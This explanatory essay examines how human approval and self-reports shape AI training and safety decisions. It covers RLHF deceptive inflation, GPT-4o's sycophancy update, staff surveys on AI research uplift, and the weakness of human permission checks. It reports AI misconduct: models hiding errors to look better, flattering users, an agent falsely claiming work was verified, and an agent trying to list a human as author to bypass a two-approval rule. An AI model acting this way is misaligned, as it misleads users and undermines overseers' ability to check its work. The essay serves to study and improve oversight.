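In an invented example of this problem, a working installation is worth 10 points, a visible failure −6, a hidden failure −8 (because the user has to discover it later), and no attempt 0. Half of all attempts succeed. An evaluator who finds no message assumes a 25% chance of a hidden failure and a 75% chance that the agent did nothing, so she values the result at −2.

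| What the agent does | True average value | Value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Installs normally | (10 − 6) / 2 = 2 | 2 |
| Installs and suppresses errors | (10 − 8) / 2 = 1 | (10 − 2) / 2 = 4 |

RLHF would teach this agent to suppress errors, a behavior called deceptive inflation. Suppressing errors would stop benefiting the agent only if the evaluator put the chance of a hidden failure above 75%.

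Making evaluators more suspicious can cause overjustification instead. In another of the paper's examples, a successful installation normally produces no message, but the agent can switch on a detailed log that the evaluator would rather not read. If she is too suspicious of a missing message, RLHF trains the agent to produce the long log every time. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who spends an hour going over last week's work with a supervisor, when fifteen minutes would have left time to plan the next steps.

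A policy counts as "deceptive" here if it makes evaluators overestimate it more and scores better as a result, whether or not the model intends anything. The theorem gives the direction of the error but not its size, so an evaluator who sees nearly everything might lose very little. However, the evaluators in the theory judge consistently by expected value, while real ones are also swayed by length and tone.

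The theory suggests that developers could partly fix the problem by building into the training procedure what the evaluator could see and what she would have inferred from it. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations where standard RLHF had failed. The method found the best policy in three of them, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the evaluator's choices did not contain enough information to work out what she wanted. With real evaluators, developers would also have to find out what each one believes when a log is empty.

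### An experiment from 2024 and its critics

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study of whether RLHF teaches models to mislead people. It used two models that were small even then, Llama-2-7B for questions about a long passage and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programming problems. For each passage question, the model chose between two possible answers and argued for its choice. A program counted as correct if it passed all of its tests, of which there were 34 on average.

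For the questions, Wen and colleagues trained the model with two reward models, one learned from people's judgements of similar arguments and the other from general preferences between chatbot answers. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model for the programming task. Instead, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because their evaluators mostly relied on a few simple tests.

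People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. The 35 people who judged answers to the passage questions had three minutes for each and could read the passage. The ten who judged the programs, all students with Python experience, had ten minutes and could run the code. Evaluators earned more money for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
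|---|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passage questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more outputs after training, although the outputs were barely more often correct. The last two columns cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so they compare judgments on the same questions. Evaluators also spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't putting in less effort. In the task-specific setting, they misjudged 58.5% of all outputs after training, which is worse than random guessing.

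Wen and colleagues report that after training, the AI's wrong answers seemed more consistent and better supported, and its wrong programs were harder to read but more likely to pass a quick check. A person short of time would judge quality by consistency, apparent support and whether a program passes a quick check.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious problems in the code for this experiment. During training, the software cut each story to a small fraction of its length. By GPT-4o's estimate, the remaining text was not enough to work out the answer in about 87% of cases. The reward models were never given the story. The model therefore usually could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could not have identified a correct answer. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code themselves,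 the model ended up giving the same letter as its answer about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the passage task with the general reward model, using the newer Llama 3.1. This time they gave both models the whole story and had the model reason before answering, and RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they used the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the improvement came from giving the models the whole story.

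The LessWrong version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original team. The team argues that shortened inputs are common outside the largest companies, and that it withheld the story from the reward model to imitate real supervisors, who don't have time to check every answer against a long document.

The reply is partly convincing about the reward model, which has the kind of limited view that Lang and colleagues analysed. It is much less convincing about the model being trained. A real developer is unlikely to ask a model thousands of questions about stories it hadn't read, and a model that cannot improve its answers can only improve its arguments. The experiment is therefore good evidence that RLHF can make wrong answers more convincing when neither the model nor the reward model has access to the facts, but poor evidence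 that ordinary RLHF does so.

The replication covered only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether the remaining wrong answers became more convincing even as their number fell. In the programming task, the software truncated only about a third of the problem descriptions, and the critics would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of that result. They still think the general risk is real and has already appeared in products whose developers optimised for user feedback rather than feedback from paid annotators, whom developers can give instructions, time and source material.

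### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The clearest case in a real product is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI describes what happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company could see that the model was too agreeable. It flattered users, and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In an example from Lambert, a user told the model they felt like both a god and a prophet, and it replied that this was "incredibly powerful". OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and started restoring the previous version on Monday.

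The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. One was a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It says the user ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy because they sometimes favour agreeable answers.

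A variant of the selection example shows how this can happen even though the better signal is still there. Suppose that a developer's main reward has a correlation of 0.6 with true benefit, that thumbs ratings have a correlation of −0.15 with it, and that the two signals are independent of each other. If the ratings get a share w of the weight, the combined reward has a correlation with benefit of

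r = [0.6 (1 − w) − 0.15 w] / √(w² + (1 − w)²).

| Weight on thumbs ratings | Correlation with benefit | Gain in benefit, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 1.06 |
| 25% | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| 50% | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| 75% | 0.05 | 0.08 |

These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published its own. In the example, a small share of bad ratings does little damage, and the answers get worse than average only if those ratings have more than 80% of the weight. But the calculation treats benefit as a single quantity, and a mixture that improves the model overall can still make it much more flattering.

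User approval also misled OpenAI when it decided to release the update. A trial with a small number of users suggested that they liked it. The company's other automated tests looked good too, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". Testing whether users like a model can't show that it has learned to be liked for the wrong reasons. The testers' impressions were useful because they didn't come from the same kind of rating that had shaped the model.

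OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The company changed several things at once and has not reported an experiment that removes only the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, so its account doesn't show how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. OpenAI also had reasons to choose its words carefully after an embarrassing release, though it blamed its own training and decision when it could have given a more flattering explanation.

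Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release even when user tests look good. In its shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said the update had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

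### Whether people prefer an AI that agrees with them

Experiments on users can show which AI behavior their ratings would reward. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 leading models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do, and found that the models did so 49% more often than people did. When given posts whose writers had been judged in the wrong by a Reddit forum's community, the models still sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

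They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, participants imagined being in a dispute that the forum had judged to be their fault, and read a reply that either approved of their behaviour or criticised it. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Participants answered on seven-point scales.

| | Change in feeling "in the right" | Change in willingness to make amends |
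|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, first experiment | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, second experiment | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the approving AI more and were more willing to use it again. Telling them the reply came from an AI rather than a person lowered their opinion of it but did not reduce its effect on their judgement.

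In the imagined disputes, participants moved away from the verdict of a large group of outsiders, which is a reasonable sign that their judgment had worsened. The live chats are harder to interpret because nobody had established who was at fault in those conflicts. Some participants may have been right, in which case a critical chatbot would have misled them. Every participant got either approval or disapproval, so the experiments cannot show whether people prefer flattery to a balanced answer or merely dislike criticism.

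*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) measured how well 24 students who were new to machine learning fixed two faulty models with the help of two chatbots. One chatbot confirmed the students' misconceptions and the other corrected them. With the agreeable chatbot, students relied on unhelpful advice in 47.4% of interactions, compared with 3% with the other, and their models performed significantly worse. Yet they rated both chatbots as equally helpful and reliable, and 71% said they had noticed no difference. The study is small, but its result corresponds to the case where r is zero. Training on these students' ratings would have rewarded a model no more for correcting misconceptions than for confirming them.

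Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested a much newer model, GPT-5.4-mini. They ran it with no special instructions and with instructions to put accuracy and independent judgement first, to be gently agreeable, or to agree even at the expense of the facts. When a simulated user kept defending a wrong answer, the model ended with the right one in 81.9% of cases under the accuracy instructions, 59.6% with no special instructions, 44.7% when told to be gently agreeable and 8.7% when told to agree regardless of the facts.

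Two hundred people then each used one of the four versions to discuss policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should be standard. They rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than every other version. It averaged 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the model with no special instructions. But the two sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the model with no special instructions. In a separate study, 198 people used the four versions to improve their emails, and an AI grader found no significant difference in the quality of the results.

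Naveed and Fain measured accuracy in a different test from the one people rated, so the participants did not knowingly choose wrong answers. They may also have rated the accuracy-first version lower because of its tone, even though it was instructed to stay respectful. If tone was the problem, a developer could raise the ratings without reducing accuracy.

Users seem to like agreement only up to a point. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared replies ranging from critical to extremely flattering. Perceived quality rose from critical replies to neutral or affirming ones, then fell once the replies became sycophantic. Perceived warmth generally followed the same pattern. Training on such ratings would push a model towards agreement, but not towards ever greater flattery. Naveed and Fain suggest that ordinary training may already have brought models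 to about the level of agreement users like. With no special instructions, GPT-5.4-mini sided with users' stated opinions 72% to 80% of the time on tests where a model that ignored those opinions would average about 50%.

Quieter kinds of sycophancy can still mislead people who recognise gushing praise. The students in Bo and colleagues' study had to judge whether technical advice was right, but they lacked the knowledge to do so. The chatbot misled them by agreeing with their mistakes, so a limit on flattery would not have helped them.

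### How much training still depends on approval

Developers also train their models on things other than approval, which is a good reply to the worry that training on approval will make models worse. OpenAI says it starts with ideal answers written by people or existing models. It then uses reward signals that cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (the company's written rules for model behavior), and whether users like it.

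Some evidence suggests that better rewards solve part of the problem. When Wen and colleagues rewarded their models for being correct, accuracy improved and the remaining errors misled evaluators far less often. Convincing answers received no reward if they were wrong.

The reward models that developers use may also be less biased than raw user ratings. In *Who's in Charge?*, the Anthropic study that found higher thumbs-up rates for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or choices, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out replies that could distort beliefs or choices, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used the reward model to select the best answers (best-of-n selection). Choosing from more answers did not much change the share of risky replies.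 The prompts were artificial and the AI that classified the replies was inconsistent, so the test could have missed a small effect. On this evidence, the reward model did not favour risky replies, as users seemed to, but it did little to discourage them either.

Rewards other than user approval protect a model least from mistaken ratings when answers are hard to check. Approval can have a small share of the weight in mathematics or programming, where programs can check many answers, but no program can check whether someone should leave their partner. Written principles and expert graders can still help with such questions, but they depend on someone's judgement of the answer, and often on the user's own description of events. User ratings could dominate in personal advice even if a developer gave them the same modest weight everywhere, because the other rewards hardly distinguish one answer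 from another.

How much weight approval gets in training current models is not public. Sharma and colleagues write that human feedback "continues to play a central role" in the later stages of training, alongside artificial examples generated from written principles. Human feedback includes both careful judgements by paid annotators and a user's quick thumbs-up. Sharma and colleagues add that most preference data records what people want in the short term. OpenAI confirmed in 2025 that it had trained on thumbs ratings, but a description from 2025 may not fit the models of late 2026.

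User approval can shape a model even if no ratings are used to train it. OpenAI's account describes testing new versions on a small share of users and comparing their ratings, preferences and usage of each version. If a company builds 16 candidate models and releases the one users like best, it is doing best-of-n selection on whole models. If approval and benefit correlate at −0.15 among those candidates, the company should expect to release a model that is less beneficial than average.

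## Safety decisions that rest on self-reports and human approval

Some safety decisions depend on people's opinions, just as a release decision does when a company picks the model its users like best. Developers have asked their own staff how capable a new model is before deciding whether it needs stronger safeguards. Users approve or reject actions that AI agents propose, and European Union law requires human oversight of some AI systems.

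### Why developers track AI's help with AI research

An AI that speeds up AI research could help build a better AI, which would speed up the research further. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gives two reasons for tracking this ability. First, progress could become so fast that the company's methods for assessing and reducing risk stop working. Second, a model that can do AI research alone may also be able to do other research and act with little supervision, which would make it more dangerous if it were misused or pursued goals its developers never intended. OpenAI also tracks AI self-improvement under its Preparedness Framework, which sets out when its models need extra safeguards.

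Anthropic's equivalent is its Responsible Scaling Policy. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, one threshold in the policy was the ability to do the whole job of a junior remote researcher. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would need to meet a certain security standard and make a written case that it had found and reduced the risks of the model pursuing the wrong goals. By April, Anthropic had replaced this threshold with a higher one. A model now crosses it if the model could substitute for all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it dramatically accelerates AI development, for example by doubling the pace of progress.

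Anthropic used to rule out such abilities with automated tests, since a model that failed them could hardly replace a researcher. Then its models began to pass nearly all the tests. Passing doesn't show that a model can do the whole job, so the company could no longer settle the question with tests and gave more weight to its staff's opinions.

### What the staff surveys asked

| Model | Who answered | Could it replace an entry-level researcher? | Reported productivity | Role in the decision |
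|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 18 staff, mostly heavy users | None said yes | Median 2×, mean 3.2× | Used alongside tests |
| Opus 4.6 | 16 staff in varied roles | Five said it already could or probably would within three months; none after follow-up | Median 2×, mean 2.5× | Main evidence |
| Mythos Preview | 18 staff, plus a separate productivity survey | One said it already could; four gave even odds within three months | About 4× (geometric mean) | Secondary to daily use |

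(Anthropic gives the first two models' figures as percentage gains, so a gain of 100% appears here as 2×.)

For Opus 4.5, Anthropic surveyed 18 employees, mostly recruited from the 30 who used its coding agent most. They spent over two hours trying the model on their own research tasks before estimating how much it raised their productivity. Anthropic would conclude that the model was below the threshold if fewer than half of them thought it could fully automate a junior researcher's job and their median productivity estimate was below 3×. Both conditions were met, but the second would have failed if the rule had used the mean, which was 3.2×. The median is a sensible choice for such a small group because one extreme answer can shift the mean, but it ignores how large the gains are for the few people who benefit most.

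The next survey deliberately included people in infrastructure and maintenance. Its mean was lower, at 2.5×, although the model was newer. The change in respondents probably explains the drop, so we can't tell from the two surveys whether AI's help was growing.

Anthropic relied most heavily on the survey for Opus 4.6. It writes that its decision "rests primarily" on the result that none of the 16 participants thought the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. At first, though, three had said this was likely and two that it was already possible. Some of these five had also given answers that didn't fit with this, such as very low estimates of their own productivity gain. Anthropic contacted all five and reports that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or became more pessimistic on reflection. The company admitted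 it was in a "gray zone" and prepared a report on the model's sabotage risks as a precaution.

METR, an outside reviewer, criticises the survey's lowest answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. If all 16 staff had thought a replacement within three months was 40% likely, they would all have ticked that box, and the company would have reported that nobody expected one.

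METR also objected that the survey opened by telling staff it was a main input to the decision, and that one heading referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. Some of the other 11 may have misread the question too, but nobody asked them, so corrections could only lower the number of answers implying more risk. One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. METR saw summaries of these conversations and found no sign of strong pressure, but it remained sceptical that staff can estimate a model's capabilities well, especially what it could do with better tools than they have tried.

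METR nonetheless agreed that the risk was very low. It based this on its own tests of the model and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. The survey may well have led to the right answer, but METR thought it was inadequate evidence.

Anthropic later relied less on the replacement question. For Mythos Preview, it surveyed 18 staff without following up, and wrote that it suspected follow-up would have softened the five more worrying answers. It gave most weight to its Responsible Scaling Officer's judgement that the model was not close to replacing its researchers. The officer based this on conversations with employees and on watching their work. This judgement is still a self-report, though from an institution instead of a sample of individuals, and Anthropic conceded that the basis for it was hard to make clear to outsiders.

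In the card for Mythos 5, a later model, Anthropic again relied mainly on daily use. It supported this with examples of failures from 886 everyday sessions and with unpublished measures that combine staff's productivity estimates with records of usage and output. For Mythos 5.1, it used similar internal measures, many of which it had redacted from its public risk report of August 2026. The report rated the risk as low, but with less confidence than before because of early signs of possible acceleration. The examples of failures are useful because readers can judge them for themselves. The redacted measures may be better evidence than a survey of 16 people, but outsiders have to take the company's word for what they show.

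### Speed, value and METR's survey

Asking people how much faster they work with AI may not show how much it adds to their research. METR gives the example of an academic who uses AI to build a small website that would otherwise have taken 30 times as long. If she spends four hours of a 40-hour week on the website and AI doesn't help with the other 36, the same work would have taken 36 + 4 × 30 = 156 hours without AI. She could truthfully report working 3.9 times as fast. But she would never have spent 120 hours on the website. It may be worth only an afternoon of her time, in which case AI has barely changed the value of her week's work.

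A company asking whether AI is accelerating its research needs to know how much AI increases the value of the work, not just its speed. METR therefore asked about both when it surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026. The respondents included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. The median reported gains were 3× for speed but only 1.4× to 2× for value. For one of the value questions, respondents estimated how many copies of themselves, with the same skills but no AI, a team would have to hire to replace them.

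On one of the three value questions, respondents also estimated past and future gains. They put the gain in the value of their work at 1.3× in March 2025 and 2× in March 2026, and expected 2.5× in March 2027. In early 2025, METR's first trial found that experienced programmers were slower with AI. The survey doesn't contradict the trial, because it reached different people doing different work, but respondents looking back evidently still believed that AI had already been helping them at that time.

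The survey's respondents were not a random sample. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, while a far higher share of its own staff and their contacts did. People with strong views about AI may have been more willing to spend time on a long survey. About 70% of participants were paid, $200 on average, which may have drawn in some people without strong views.

METR looked closely at the seven respondents who answered 10× or more to at least two value questions. It could see the finished work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It doubted two other claims and lacked the information to judge another two. The seventh person seemed to have agents producing an impressive amount of work, though METR thought the gain was more in the amount of output than in its value. These were the most extreme answers, so they are weak evidence about whether a typical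 answer of 2× is too high.

METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They knew about the earlier trial, and METR weakly favours the explanation that this led them to give more accurate estimates. They may instead have overcorrected, or they may do work that AI helps with less. If knowing about past errors does improve estimates, telling respondents about those errors would be an easy way to improve any survey. But nobody measured the staff's actual gains, so their lower estimates may not be more accurate.

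METR recommends that AI companies define their central question carefully, ask about value, survey more people, and ask managers or productivity researchers instead of the individuals using the tools. Asking managers is the most doubtful of these suggestions. METR reasons that managers already have to judge whether spending on AI pays off. But managers in other industries tend to report more benefit from AI than their workers do, and a manager who chose a tool has a reason to think well of it. Productivity researchers seem a safer choice.

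In its review of the Opus 4.6 survey, METR also asked for neutral wording and an answer option meaning "very unlikely", such as a chance below 1%. These changes would make an opinion easier to interpret, but they can't make it accurate. An accurate judgment requires evidence other than self-report, such as measured progress on fixed tasks.

### Which way the errors cut

An overestimate of AI's help isn't always dangerous. If staff exaggerate, a company may conclude that it has crossed its threshold before it actually has, and pay for security and safety work earlier than it needed to. If an exaggerated estimate is still below the threshold, that strengthens the case that the threshold hasn't been crossed. The median estimate for Opus 4.5 was 2× and the threshold was 3×, so if those 18 people were too optimistic, the true median was even further below the threshold.

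Underestimates are more worrying than overestimates because they can delay safeguards. In the same survey, a researcher may overestimate how much time the AI saves her and underestimate how close it is to doing her job, perhaps because she has never tried running it with better tools or unattended for a week.

How a company interprets staff's self-reports can also delay safeguards. Staff estimated that they were about four times as productive with Mythos Preview as they would be with no AI, but Anthropic estimated that overall progress was less than twice as fast. Anthropic explained that faster staff don't supply the computing power research needs to test ideas at scale, and that each additional unit of research effort yields less than the last. It estimated that staff would need about ten times the uplift they reported before overall progress doubled.

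A simple formula shows how much depends on that adjustment. Suppose that a staff productivity multiplier of u speeds up progress by a factor of u^ε, where the elasticity ε measures how strongly progress responds to research effort. If the pace of progress doubles only when u reaches 40, then ε is ln 2 / ln 40, or about 0.19. Anthropic has not published its formula, so this is only a rough reconstruction. The last column shows what would happen if ε were higher.

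| True staff uplift | Progress if ε = 0.19 | Progress if ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.14× | 1.41× |
| 4× | 1.30× | 2.00× |
| 8× | 1.48× | 2.83× |

With the lower elasticity, even an 8× uplift would leave progress well short of doubling, so it hardly matters whether staff overestimated their gains. With the higher one, a true uplift of 4× would reach the threshold but 2× would not, so the result depends on how accurate the self-reports are. The company's estimate of the elasticity therefore matters at least as much as its staff's estimates of their own gains, and outsiders have less information about it.

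Other readers have questioned the 4× figure itself. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that the figure's meaning is unclear. On one straightforward reading, Anthropic's AI is as valuable to the company as having every technical employee do four hours of equally good work for each hour they work now. If that were true, the article argues, people should expect powerful AI much sooner. After testing Mythos 5.1, METR wrote in a statement that Anthropic published that it suspected the original self-reports were too high.

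That suspicion is reasonable given the earlier trials, but discounting self-reports is safe only if someone keeps measuring how large the error is. Suppose a company learns that its staff report twice the true uplift, and halves every figure from then on. If a later model makes them four times as productive, and by then they judge the uplift correctly, the company will record only 2× and miss the acceleration that the survey was meant to detect.

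### Approving what an agent does

Human approval is a more direct safeguard than a survey, because a person can stop an action before it happens. AI coding agents can run commands that delete files or publish private data, so many ask the user's permission first. Anthropic decided to stop relying on these requests in its own agent, Claude Code. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and almost half of active users of the command-line version have written a rule that approves some commands automatically.

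An approval rate of 97% can't show whether users are paying attention. Suppose that an agent makes 1,000 requests and the user rejects 30:

| Dangerous requests | Dangerous ones rejected | Harmless ones rejected | Dangerous ones approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 97% |
| 10 | 1 | 29 | 9 | 97% |
| 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 97% |

The first user reviewed perfectly, the second missed nearly every dangerous request, and the third had none to find. The rejection rate does set an upper limit on how many dangerous requests a user stopped. Someone who rejected 30 requests can't have stopped more than 30 dangerous ones, so if other evidence showed that 50 were dangerous, at least 20 got through.

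The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, so they don't approve everything. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they look harder at plans. But a user may reject a safe plan because she wants the work done differently, whereas she is unlikely to have a preference about a routine command that lists files. So the two rates don't show how well people spot danger in plans or commands.

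Anthropic had a research vendor test 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Of the 1,053, 143 (13.6%) rejected the command. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its automatic classifier, a program that decides whether to block an action, and it blocked 937 (89%).

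The classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers blocked only six that the classifier had allowed. Both blocked another 137. Adding human approval as a second layer would therefore have raised the total blocked in this test from 937 to 943, a gain of about half a percentage point.

Testers also got worse at blocking dangerous commands as a session went on. They blocked about 17% of those that appeared early, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. This fits earlier research on automation bias, in which people stop looking closely at a system that is nearly always right.

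The testers were working in an artificial environment with nothing of their own to lose, and developers may be more careful with a real customer database. But even if real developers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss more than half. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, since people get more use out of an agent that interrupts them less. Its data from real use are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those using the classifier. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

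Anthropic made the classifier the default for individual and team plans in August 2026 but still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice is compatible with the test, because a person who sees two requests a day can give each more thought than one who sees 200.

Approvers also depend on what the agent tells them. Anthropic found that in 16 of the 886 sessions with Mythos 5, the model had reported work as finished or verified when it wasn't. In one, it told a user that a revenue report had been "verified end-to-end" after running only preliminary checks, and the report failed as soon as the user ran it. If the user had approved the report and passed it on without running it, they would have relied on a test that never took place.

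An agent may even change how much approval it needs. In another session, a proposed code change required two human approvals because an AI had written it. The model followed a note it had saved earlier and tried to list the human user as the author so that one approval would be enough. An automatic permission check blocked the attempt. If it had succeeded, anyone auditing the approvals would have seen a properly approved change.

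### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and some medical devices. Under Article 14, companies that supply such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output, override or ignore that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article names. A separate article requires organisations that use the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

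The rule is stricter for systems that identify people at a distance, for example from camera footage. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law allows exceptions for policing, migration and border control. Separate checks make sense because a second person who knows the first one's answer may simply agree with it. But both people can still make the same mistake if the system's suggestion misleads them.

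Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 14 was to apply from 2 August 2026 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to move the two dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, which would mean that no supplier has to comply yet.

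Article 14 requires that overseers be able to notice errors and step in, but it sets no minimum for how many errors they must catch. A supplier could explain automation bias in the manual, provide a stop button, and still have a system whose overseers miss most of its mistakes. Awareness of the bias also helped only partly in Skitka's flight simulations, where it reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

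Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the duty to enable awareness of automation bias falls mainly on suppliers, although much of the bias comes from the setting in which people use a system. For example, a supplier can't control whether a hospital gives each doctor 10 scans an hour or 60. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards supporting the Act should refer to current research on automation bias, which would give regulators something more specific to check.

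### Whether oversight rules legitimise flawed systems

The legal scholar Ben Green makes a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. Some ban fully automated decisions, some stress that officials may depart from the algorithm's advice, and others demand "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that all of them assume people can judge an algorithm's advice and correct its errors, though experiments show that people are poor at both.

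Green thinks such rules also do harm, because they make it easier to defend an algorithm that should not be in use. An agency facing criticism of a biased risk score can reply that the score is only advice and that an official makes the decision. The official then takes the blame for errors she had little chance of catching, and neither the agency nor the vendor has to fix the score.

Green would reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review the case and approve or reject it. Anthropic's test of permission requests is roughly the kind of evidence he has in mind. It also shows that such a requirement could change decisions, because before the test the company could have pointed to millions of human approvals as a safeguard.

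One reply is that people in these roles do more than catch errors. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, describe other purposes, such as giving someone affected by a decision a person to appeal to, making someone answerable for the decision, or slowing the process down. An official who rarely spots a wrong score may still do these things well. This is a reason to keep people involved, but not to count them as a check on accuracy. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to specify which purpose a person serves and to give that person what they need to serve it.

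Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, accepts that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, and concludes that institutions should plan for this. Democracies already do so with officials by limiting their terms, making them give reasons and letting others review their decisions. Laux would apply similar principles to the people who oversee AI. This is close to Green's position, since both want somebody to check the overseers. The main difference is that Green would settle more questions before an agency adopts the system.

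Green's claim about legitimacy is harder to test than his claim about ability. A survey of policies shows what they require, but not how many agencies would have abandoned a flawed algorithm if they couldn't have promised human oversight. Some might have used it without oversight. The objection is also weaker when a system is more accurate than the people who would otherwise decide, because the system is then worth having even if the overseer adds little. It is strongest when the algorithm is poor and the promise of human oversight is the main argument for using it.

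## Ways to check and correct users' judgements

Green and Laux both want somebody to check the people who oversee AI. Checking them requires a measurement to compare with their judgement, such as how long the work takes without AI, whether the task succeeded, or how many errors a reviewer missed. Researchers have also tried to improve people's judgement directly and to collect ratings later, when people know more.

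### Measuring the time saved

In both its trials, METR measured how much time AI saves by randomly choosing which tasks developers could use it for. Many developers in the second trial avoided work they might have to do without AI, and METR afterwards listed other methods it might use. The table shows what each method would improve, and also covers the related idea of asking a model to estimate how long a task would take without AI.

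| Method | What it improves | Main weakness | If people refuse to work without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomise each task | Compares the same people with and without AI | People can choose which tasks to submit | They decline to join, or withhold the tasks where AI helps most |
| Randomise each person | Removes much of the reason to withhold particular tasks | Needs many more people | More decline, since they might have to do everything without AI |
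| Short, intensive periods, perhaps with higher pay | More people follow the rules | Misses slow effects, such as learning | Fewer refuse, but the keenest users still may |
| Fixed tasks | Nobody can withhold a task | The tasks may not resemble real work | They can still decline to join |
| Time logs | Cover ordinary work cheaply | Hard to keep when several agents run at once | The logs contain no unaided time |
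| Model estimates | Nobody has to work without AI | Hard to check | Refusal doesn't matter, but a guess replaces a measurement |

Randomising by person requires a larger trial because one developer's tasks resemble one another. If each developer does m tasks whose times have a correlation of ρ, then N tasks give only as much information as N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. In a trial about the size of METR's second, with 800 tasks at 14 per developer, a correlation of 0.3 would make the 800 tasks as informative as about 163 independent ones. Randomising by task largely avoids this loss, because a slow developer raises the average time in both groups.

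None of these trials can measure how much AI helps people who won't take part. Researchers can let everyone keep AI and compare two models, as METR did with Fable 5 and Opus 4.6, but that measures only how much better the newer model is.

Even if nobody refuses to take part, a trial measures only AI's average effect. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, re-analysed METR's first trial and found that AI could have saved time on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the 246 tasks. The range is wide because the developers did each task only once, either with AI or without it.

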